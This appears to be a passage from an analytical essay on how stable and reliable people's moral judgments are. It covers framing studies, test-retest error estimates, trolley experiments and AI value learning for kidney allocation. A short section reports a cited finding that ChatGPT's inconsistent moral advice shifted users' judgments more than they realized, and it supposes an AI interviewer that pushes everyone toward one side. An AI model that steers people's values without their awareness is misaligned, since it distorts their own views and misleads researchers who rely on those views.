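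Demaree-Cotton also treats 80% unchanged as 80% reliable, which confuses two senses of "reliable", consistent and accurate. A verdict can stay the same under every rewording and still be wrong. But a verdict that depends on framing is right under one of the two descriptions. If 20% of verdicts depend on framing and half of the people see each description, at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong.

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants in total. The experiments described the same options either positively, for example as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. In comparisons between groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after they corrected for small studies with weak results that had probably gone unpublished. They concluded that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton had suggested.

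The two estimates are closer than they sound. If people are otherwise evenly divided and their leanings follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% favour an option under one wording and 40% under the other. That 20-point gap matches Demaree-Cotton's average, while the corrected effect corresponds to a gap of only about 9 points. About 85% of the effects in the comparison between groups came from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or a variant of it. Demaree-Cotton had excluded that problem because participants say which programme they favour, and they can favour one without judging the other morally wrong.

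Several influences may also act on a verdict at once. If wording, order and mood each had an independent 20% chance of determining it, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry and replies that nobody had yet tested how such influences combine.

### Selective debunking

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that no single influence is likely to discredit moral beliefs in general. To debunk a belief, in their sense, is to show that people hold it on bad grounds, though the belief may still be true. A debunking argument needs an empirical premise, that the belief rests mainly on some process, and a normative one, that the process is a poor guide to right and wrong. Kumar and May think that for any large class of moral beliefs, making one premise plausible tends to make the other implausible.

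Framing, such as the wording or order of cases, is plainly a poor guide, but it is rarely the main basis for a moral belief. Most people would condemn someone who deliberately poisoned a co-worker, and Kumar and May know of no experiment in which wording or order reversed a judgment like that. Evolution may have shaped nearly all moral beliefs, but partly by making people care about fairness and the suffering of others, and those concerns are not obviously poor guides.

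Part of their case against framing is weaker. They observe that in most experiments the average rating stays on the same side of the scale when the wording or order changes. But the average can stay on the same side even when many individuals cross the midpoint in both directions.

They recommend a narrower argument about pairs of cases. If a person judges two similar cases differently mainly because of a morally irrelevant feature, that person is not justified in holding both verdicts. Experiments suit this argument because they are better at showing why two verdicts differ than at identifying everything that influenced either one.

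One of Kumar and May's examples is a study of judges who granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the study shows only that the judges were treating like cases differently. Many readers concluded that hungry judges are too harsh, but judges may instead be too lenient after eating. Kumar and May caution that a single study is not enough. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come up at the end of a session, so the cases before and after meals may not have been alike.

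The narrower argument can still undermine a general principle. Philosophers defend the doctrine of double effect partly by citing the contrast between people's verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases. If people draw that contrast only because pushing involves physical contact, it no longer supports the doctrine. Kumar and May consider the explanation of the contrast unsettled, and they warn that a poor description can make a relevant feature look irrelevant. For example, someone who supports affirmative action for one group but not another may seem to be responding to skin colour when they are responding to a history of mistreatment.

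### What a rate of change implies

When people answer exactly the same case twice, no argument is needed about whether two cases are alike. Suppose everyone gives one of two opposite verdicts on each occasion, and a share *d* of people switch although nothing relevant has changed. If one verdict is correct, each person who switched was wrong exactly once. In a group of 100 people with *d* = 0.14, the 14 who switched gave at least 14 wrong answers out of the group's 200, which is 7%. In general:

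share of wrong answers ≥ *d*/2

This is only a minimum, because some of the people who did not switch may have been wrong both times. Estimating how many requires further assumptions. The simplest are that every answer has the same probability *p* of being wrong and that errors on the two occasions are independent. A person switches by being wrong and then right, or right and then wrong, and each sequence has probability *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore:

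*d* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint within about a week. For *d* = 0.14, the formula gives a *p* of about 0.08. This is only slightly above the 7% minimum because, in the model, only about 0.6% of people are wrong on both occasions.

The equation has a second solution, about 0.92, because people who are nearly always wrong switch answers as often as people who are nearly always right. Choosing the lower figure therefore requires assuming that people are right more often than not.

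The assumption that all answers are equally error-prone is false, since a rating that had changed once was more likely to change again. The average error rate can still be bounded if errors are independent and nobody is more likely to be wrong than right. Under those conditions, 2*p*(1 − *p*) is at least as large as *p*, so the average cannot exceed *d*, and it must lie between about 8% and 14%. It would reach 14% if 28% of answers were coin tosses and all the others were correct.

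However, errors may not be independent. When someone remembers a wrong answer and repeats it, they don't switch, so *d* is too low. Some switches may also be slips in using the scale. In that case, *p* measures how often the recorded answer is wrong, and the person's considered view could be wrong less often.

The derivation also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and that the answer is the same on both occasions. If it is indeterminate whether one should divert the gas, neither verdict is an error. If diverting it is optional, "should" and "should not" are both wrong, and the true error rate is higher than the calculated one. The 14% also leaves out another 11% or so who moved onto or off the midpoint, "neither". Whether to count them depends on whether declining to take a side is a mistake.

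Even an 8% error rate can be a problem for a philosopher who tests a theory against many cases, because all or most of the verdicts need to be right. If each of ten verdicts independently has a 92% chance of being correct, there is about a 43% chance that all ten are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that the acceptable error rate depends on how bad a mistake would be, just as an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard.

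### Errors that people repeat

Repeating a question cannot detect an error that a person makes every time. If everybody in a slave-owning society said each week that slavery is permissible, *d* would be 0 and every answer would be wrong.

The estimate can also fail badly in a less extreme case. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 have a lasting view that is correct and 40 have one that is mistaken, and everyone answers against their own view about 8% of the time. The rate of switching is again 14%, the same as if all 100 had the correct view, but about 42% of the answers are wrong. The calculation fails because 40 of the people are more likely to be wrong than right.

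Disagreement between people reveals some of these errors. If 60% of a group permit an act and 40% forbid it, and one answer is correct for everyone, then at least 40% are wrong, even if they never change their answers. Disagreement about a divisive case is therefore much stronger evidence of error than a 14% rate of switching, but it depends on a stronger assumption. A relativist who thinks right and wrong depend on each person's standards can accept that two people who disagree are both correct. The relativist would find it harder to say this about one person who gives opposite verdicts a week apart while keeping the same standards.

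Agreement and stability cannot establish that a verdict is correct, since everyone may share an error. To detect a shared error, someone has to argue against the verdict, and that argument will usually rely on other moral judgments.

### Are values discovered or constructed?

A person may also change an answer because they had no settled view to report. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic compares people stating their values to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. People may perceive their values imperfectly, know them directly, or form them while answering. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third possibility, at least for complex and unfamiliar choices.

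Baruch Fischhoff described a similar range of views in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). At one end is the view that people have settled values on almost anything a researcher might ask about, so the main task is to word the question clearly. At the other end is the view that people have settled values only on familiar matters and must work out the rest from some basic values. Many people fall between the two, with a partial view that leaves out considerations they would care about if somebody mentioned them.

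Much of Slovic's evidence comes from gambling. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people a choice between a bet with a likely but modest win and one with an unlikely but large win. For one pair, people chose the two bets about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked for a higher price to give up the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result and tested 13 possible objections, but people still reversed their preferences.

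A problem about road safety comes closer to morality. It involved two programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. The two methods would lead an official who wanted to follow public values to opposite decisions.

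These results do not prove that people have no underlying preferences. When Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the source of the gambling reversals, they found that nearly two-thirds came from people pricing the riskier bet too high compared with their own choices. Perhaps people do have a preference, and asking for a price distorts it by drawing attention to the prize. Slovic warns that calling this "overpricing" does not make choosing the true measure and pricing the biased one. But the pattern fits the view that people report existing preferences imperfectly about as well as the view that they form preferences when asked.

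Two teams of economists eventually eliminated the reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through this kind of practice. But the penalties may have taught people to be consistent without revealing anything they had wanted beforehand. Moral judgment has no close equivalent to these markets, because people don't lose money when they give conflicting verdicts about trolley cases.

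Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that many psychologists think lasting moral values structure people's judgments. On this view, someone who values honesty should condemn lies to friends, strangers and colleagues alike, and should at least judge the same case the same way twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore take frequent changes of verdict as evidence against the view. But most verdicts did not change sides, and a person's average answer over several dilemmas is fairly stable, which would be surprising if people had no lasting values.

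The most plausible account seems close to Fischhoff's idea of basic values. People have lasting commitments, such as that killing is wrong and that more deaths are worse than fewer, but many have never settled how to weigh them against each other. They have to do so when a researcher asks about the footbridge case, and the wording or kind of question can affect their answer. A verdict formed this way can be reasonable, but it can also be wrong about what is permissible.

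If people form some values while answering, the questioner is partly responsible for those values. Slovic quotes a proposal that researchers who ask people to value the environment should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", helping them build a view they can defend. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's concern that doctors, who help form a patient's preferences simply by describing the options, should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. A moral interviewer who points out conflicts is in much the same position.

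### Hypothetical answers and real shocks

Researchers can also observe people's conduct to find out whether they hold the values they express. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), participants first judged hypothetical dilemmas about people. Later, in a laboratory, they faced two cages connected to an electroshock machine, which was about to shock five mice in one cage unless they pressed a button to shock a single mouse in the other. They were not told that the machine gave no real shocks. Another group only imagined the choice.

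About 84% of participants who faced the mice pressed the button, while 66% of those who imagined the situation said they would, so refusal was about twice as common in the imagined version. Participants' earlier answers to dilemmas about people did not predict who pressed the button, although they did predict some of what participants thought and felt about the decision. Bostyn also said in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* that the individual differences that usually predict hypothetical judgments did not predict behaviour.

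One objection is that mice are not people. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour* reports that the researchers replied that the moral conflict is the same and that participants' empathy for animals made no difference to the findings. This reply is not fully convincing, because a person can feel sorry for a mouse without believing that it has a right not to be sacrificed. So someone who would never push the man could consistently press the button. But the objection does not explain the gap between 84% and 66%, since both groups were deciding about mice.

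The failure of hypothetical answers to predict behaviour is also less striking than it sounds, because the researchers recorded only one decision per person and most people made the same one. Even if the answers followed a normal curve and ranked everyone perfectly by their willingness to press, their correlation with a yes-or-no decision that 84% of people made the same way would be only about 0.66. A modest real relationship would produce a much smaller correlation, which a single experiment could easily miss. Some participants may also have suspected that the shocks were fake, which would have given them less reason to hesitate.

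Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied that trolley dilemmas are mainly for studying how people think, which is a different task from predicting behaviour. This is a fair defence of using the dilemmas in research on moral reasoning, but it does not help somebody who wants to learn a person's values from the answers. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) stood by their conclusion that people react differently to real dilemmas than to hypothetical ones.

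Even a clear mismatch between answers and conduct would not show which one expresses the person's values. People sometimes do what they sincerely believe is wrong, and someone who presses the button under time pressure may regret it. The real situation may also make a person notice something they had failed to imagine.

A later experiment used human recipients and real, though minor, physical harm. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Coenye, Taquet and colleagues, 2024) describes 438 participants who could let two people receive painful electric shocks or shock a third person instead. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies of this kind, in which the potential recipients were working with the researchers. This time, answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Neither the sex of the people at risk nor how close participants were to them made a significant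 difference.

The result suggests that the earlier study found no relationship partly because it used mice, or because of some other feature of its design. Answers to hypothetical cases do seem to carry some information about how people act. But a moderate relationship is more useful for comparing groups than for predicting what one person will do, and people may behave differently when somebody could die.

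Participants in these studies faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time. Most of those who switched did so to share the harm fairly among the people at risk, so the first shock had given them a reason to choose differently. It would therefore be a mistake to enter 0.33 into the earlier formula, which would give an error rate of about 21%. The question of sharing harm fairly doesn't arise in the usual hypothetical dilemmas, because each one involves new strangers and ends after a single decision.

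## Learning a person's values from their answers

Some researchers collect case judgments so that a machine can act on them. Inferring what people value from their answers or choices is called value learning. A hospital computer, for example, will have to handle cases the researcher never asked about, so the researcher has to fit a model that predicts the person's verdicts on new cases. Instability in the person's answers carries over into the model.

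Much of this work concerns kidney allocation. More patients need kidneys than can get them, and choosing who gets one raises moral questions, such as whether it matters that a patient has children. Researchers describe two invented patients and ask people which should get the only available kidney.

### Turning choices into weights

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this use of it, every feature of a patient has a weight. To compare patients A and B, you multiply each weight by the difference between the patients on that feature and add up the results:

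ln(P(A) / P(B)) = *w*₁(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + *w*₂(*A*₂ − *B*₂) + …

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the person chooses A and B, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

Suppose a person's weights are 0.4 per dependent and 0.2 per year on the waiting list. A has two more dependents than B, and B has waited three years longer. A's score exceeds B's by 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The odds of the person choosing A are e^0.2, or about 1.22 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.55.

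A researcher uses a computer to find the weights that would make the person's choices most probable. The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, and here one dependent counts as much as two years of waiting. The size of the weights shows how consistently the person applies that trade-off. If both weights were ten times as large, the trade-off would be the same, but the sum would be 2 and the probability of choosing A about 0.88. A careless person therefore gets smaller weights than a careful one with the same values.

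A machine also has to turn the probability into a decision. If it always picks the patient with the higher score, A gets the kidney every time, even though the person would have chosen B in 45% of such cases.

### The same patients, several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how well such models stay accurate over time. They invited members of the public to five sessions over up to two weeks. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who keep coming back and pass attention checks are probably more careful than average, so instability may have been higher in the full group.

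Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, including dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, drinking before the diagnosis and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged so that people would not recognise them. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient, and in the last two, four features favoured each patient.

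On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every factor favoured one patient.

These percentages measure how often a person gave their less common answer, not how often they switched. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten has an instability of 20%, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers disagree, which is 36%. The 20% therefore can't be compared with the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint in the week-apart study of sacrificial dilemmas. An instability of 20% is also high for this measure. A person who tossed a coin six times would average only about 34%, because one side would usually come up more often by luck.

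The researchers also estimated how difficult each comparison was for each person, using weights fitted to that person's other answers. A comparison counted as difficult if the two patients' scores were close. People's answers were less stable on difficult comparisons, and when they used more features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just noise.

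The link with difficulty only weakly supports that conclusion, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts it even for someone whose values never change. Such a person should give their less usual answer 45% of the time when the two options' scores differ by 0.2, but only about 5% of the time when they differ by 3. The link makes inattention a less likely explanation, since inattentive people would presumably make mistakes on the easy comparisons too.

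### Do the weights themselves change?

To look for changes in how people decide, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed slightly less when more time had passed between sessions (correlation −0.12). Noise alone should affect sessions a day apart as much as sessions a week apart, so this is some evidence of a real but slight drift in how people decide.

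The researchers then divided people at the median on each kind of stability. The 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable came to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Another 153 were relatively unstable in both respects, and the researchers report that these people changed the importance they gave to different features a great deal. Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change so far. But a running total of changes can only go up, so imprecise estimates from 60 answers would make it rise even if people's weights never changed.

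Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and much smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. When nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, individuals gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. In comparisons that divided people, individuals departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second experiment answered every repeated comparison consistently. Unusual answers took an average of one to five seconds longer than usual ones, which again suggests that people were hesitating more than rushing.

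The same researchers fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the second experiment, the results for one type of model were:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Different people | 73% |
| The same person in different sessions | 80% |
| A simulated person who follows one fixed rule | 89% |

The last row shows that 60 answers are too few to learn exactly how even a perfectly consistent person decides. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But the simulated person never wavers, so there would also be a gap if real people kept the same weights and wavered at random. A fairer comparison would simulate someone with fixed weights who departs from their usual answer as often as real people do.

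The small difference between 73% and 80% is more troubling for anyone who wants to model individuals, because it means that a model of your Monday answers predicts a model of your Thursday answers only slightly better than a model of a stranger's answers does.

### What instability does to prediction

In the study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues also measured how often models mispredicted choices they had not been fitted on. One was a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a neural network calculates each patient's score. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors in every group.

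The researchers next fitted models to the answers from one session and tested them on later sessions. For the most unstable people, the models made more errors as the number of questions between the fitted answers and the predicted one grew. This trend was statistically significant for models fitted to the first, third and fourth sessions, and fell just short of significance for the second.

Part of the overall loss is little evidence about the models, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a person picks A 80% of the time, a model that has learned this exactly will predict A and be wrong 20% of the time. Comparing predictions with a person's usual answer over many repetitions would better test whether the model had learned that person's lasting view. The growth in errors over time is harder to explain by this inconsistency, so it is better evidence that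 some people's views had changed.

### How people say they decide

A weighted sum can also fail because people do not add up features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of choice. Half of them described thresholds or other rules that do not fit a constant weight. One counted whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because one child losing a parent seemed as terrible as two. Some thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

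In the worked example, A's two extra dependents add 0.8 to the score no matter how many B has. But if B has one dependent and A has three, a person who cares only whether someone has any dependents would ignore the difference. The score would then be −0.6, and the probability of choosing A would fall from 0.55 to 0.35.

Other participants let one feature affect the importance of another. Two said dependents matter only if the patient or the dependents are young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. One compared years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close.

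Researchers can add terms for such combinations, but eight features form 28 pairs, which brings the total to 36 weights. Sixty choices would be far too few to estimate all of them for most people. Asking people for their rules could narrow down which pairs to include. Four of the 20 people changed their minds while talking. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but then used it in a hard case as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

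These accounts show how people explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them. In the study of 404 people, those who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the steadiest answers seem to have named more features than their choices depended on. The safest way to use a stated rule is therefore to build it into a model and check whether that model predicts new choices better than one with plain weights.

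### Choosing the next question

A computer can save time by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers, a technique called active learning. If it can already predict with 95% confidence that a person would pick A, asking adds little information, so it chooses pairs it can't yet predict. But these are often pairs the person is nearly undecided about, which people answer least consistently.

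Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined this problem with simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. The better of two adaptive methods still beat random questions when the simulated people wavered only on close calls. It lost its advantage when their values changed drastically and the cases had many features, because it had chosen its questions to fit values they no longer held. Adaptive and random questions also did about equally well when the simulated people decided very differently from how the model assumed, for example by following a short series of rules when the model assumed they weighed features. Both failures seem quite possible with real people, given what the interviews found, but we cannot learn from simulations how common they are.

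Language models can adapt the wording as well as the choice of case. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes. Depending on the group, it invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. The researchers call this generative active task elicitation. They tried it on reading preferences, rules for valid email addresses, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted each person's verdicts on new cases.

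For the moral question, the conversations helped GPT-4 predict people's judgments better than it could with no information about them, but not significantly better than when people wrote a paragraph about their views. With only 20 to 30 people per method, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

One participant in the email task shows why cases may help. This person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. If a questioner had raised the .edu case during the interview, they could have asked which answer the person meant.

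### Longer interviews

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to find values that people would endorse on reflection. They tested this method, which they call moral graph elicitation, on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Participants picked a contentious question that someone might ask an AI, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the AI should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to.

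The chatbot then wrote a "values card", a short list of such considerations. One was whether the AI could help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Participants then saw pairs of cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation. These judgments were combined using a ranking method that Google's founders developed for web pages. A value gained support if people judged it wiser than another well-supported value.

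About 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89% felt the process represented them well. This is evidence that people accepted the result, which matters if an AI is to act on it, but it is weaker evidence that they already held those values. Many Swedish survey respondents defended answers they had never given, and accepting a sympathetic chatbot's summary is easier than that. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what was important to them, as one would expect if they had partly constructed the value during the conversation.

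Su, Liu and Hu (2026) directly tested whether an interview reveals how somebody will decide, with disappointing results. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten questions on fixed psychological topics and then three to five based on the person's answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas about conflicting values or obligations, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

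| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The ten main questions only | 39.5% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Any benefit could be at most about three percentage points, given the uncertainty in these figures. For the 26 people who had also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the adaptive follow-ups were no better (40.2% against 39.4%).

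To find out why, the researchers had a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the transcripts. In 85% of the wrong predictions it examined, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. When it looked for evidence without knowing the answers, it found something relevant about half the time, usually a general attitude. But this evidence pointed to the person's own choice in only 35% of those cases, while the most common answer was right in 48%. Someone may sincerely say that they value loyalty without having decided what they would do if a friend broke the law.

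Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal a person's traits but not how the person decides. The claim about decisions seems well supported for broad interviews about a person's life, but the claim about traits has less support. The follow-up questions raised GPT-5's success at guessing people's Myers-Briggs personality type from 33% to 54%, with two guesses allowed, but they made almost no difference for the Big Five, a better-established set of traits.

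The participants also answered each dilemma only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own answers. Interviews did better at predicting survey answers in other work that the paper reviews. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues found that agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers at a large fraction of the rate at which people repeated their own. Interviews presumably reveal attitudes people have already formed more easily than choices they have never had to make.

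The practical lesson is to ask about situations that resemble the decisions one wants to predict. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), for example, a language model inferred people's views on privacy from how they played a role-playing game. A few days later, the researchers checked its predictions with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the players would scan a code on a flyer to get a discount at a café.

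### When the interviewer is an AI

An AI interviewer could change the values it is supposed to record. Moore's participants reversed many moral judgments after hearing an expert's opinion, and an AI's advice can have a similar effect. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice shifted users' judgments more than they realized.

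Inconsistent advice from an AI at least pushes different people in different directions. If the AI always favored the same side, it would push everyone toward that side, and a researcher might mistake the result for public agreement.

An interviewer that only asks questions should have less influence than one that gives advice. Li and colleagues tested for influence by comparing people GPT-4 had questioned with people who had written a paragraph. Similar shares of both groups answered "yes" to each test case. This is mildly reassuring, but changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out, and the groups were small. Writing a paragraph may also change a person's views. A better experiment would record verdicts before and after the conversation, with a control group that talks to the AI about something else.

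The choice of questions can influence people too. If the AI asks only about patients' children, a person may come to give children more weight even if the AI never states an opinion. Researchers could detect this by randomly assigning people to interviewers that ask about different features first, then comparing the fitted weights.

### Which answer should count?

If a person's answers change, a machine cannot match all of them. Suppose the person in the kidney example starts with a weight of 0.2 per year of waiting and ends with 0.3, while the weight on dependents stays at 0.4. The first model gives A a score of 0.2, so A gets the kidney. The latest model gives 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.1, so B gets it. Averaging the two waiting weights gives 0.25 and a score of 0.05, so the kidney goes to A again, though only just.

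A person gives their first answer before other questions have tired them or suggested a view, but also when they have thought least about the problem. Their latest answer reflects whatever they have learned, along with any fatigue and any pressure from the interviewer. Averaging the answers works well if they fluctuate temporarily around a lasting view. If the person has changed their mind for a good reason, the average mixes a view they have rejected with the one they now hold.

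Keswani and colleagues therefore argue, based on the study of 404 people, that which answers an AI should follow depends on why the answers changed. The steadier participants came to rely more on one feature. They may have been tired, in which case an AI should follow their earlier, fuller judgments, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Their choices would look the same in either case, so someone has to ask them why their answers changed.

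Researchers could also ask people which answers they endorse on reflection, and use those. For example, a researcher could show someone the trade-off fitted to their choices, that one dependent counts as much as two years of waiting, along with a few of their choices that conflict with it, and ask what they stand by. People could then reject influences on their choices that they disapprove of. Someone who sees that their choices penalise heavy drinkers may decide that past drinking should not count, whereas a machine that had learned only from those choices would keep penalising heavy drinkers.

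People may go along with whatever the researcher shows them, and may endorse something else next week. But endorsement still seems the best of the options for high-stakes decisions, provided the researcher makes it easy to disagree and later checks the endorsed weights against new cases.

Some people will remain undecided between two patients even then. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients still care who gets the kidney, though the person judging the case may have no preference. A program could report the tie to a doctor or draw lots, and either seems fairer than deciding every such case by a score difference of 0.05.

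### What people would want if they knew more

Reflection in an interview lasts minutes or hours. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed extending it much further by having a very capable AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act on those wishes where they agreed across people.

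If somebody asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a helpful assistant would hand over box B. Similarly, if a person gives a patient priority because of a mistaken belief about dialysis, an AI should presumably follow the choice the person would make if they had the facts right.

Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where what a person would come to want is unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where the person's wishes contradict each other. Unstable answers to a dilemma could be a sign of either. He wanted the AI to hold back where it could not extrapolate with confidence.

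In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised deeper objections to relying on idealized values. There are many ways to make a person better informed and more reflective, and they may lead to different values. For instance, hearing the same arguments in a different order might leave the person with different values. Choosing one of these ways as the right one is itself a value judgment. We could ask the person which they prefer, but their present views may not settle the question.

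The order effects among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem give this worry some empirical support. They are a reason not to assume that reflection would remove such differences, though they do not show that the differences would survive unlimited reflection.

Carlsmith also asks why the idealized self should have authority over the actual one. A version of you that had thought for a million years might care about things you find pointless or repellent. You could treat its opinion as advice without being bound by it. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes have to decide what to value, because there is no hidden answer to discover.

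This suggests that an AI can safely correct a mistaken belief or an obvious slip if it tells the person what it has changed. It has much less basis for predicting how someone would settle a trade-off for the first time. Learning more about dialysis may change a person's idea of what three years of waiting are like, but they still have to decide how many dependents those years should outweigh.
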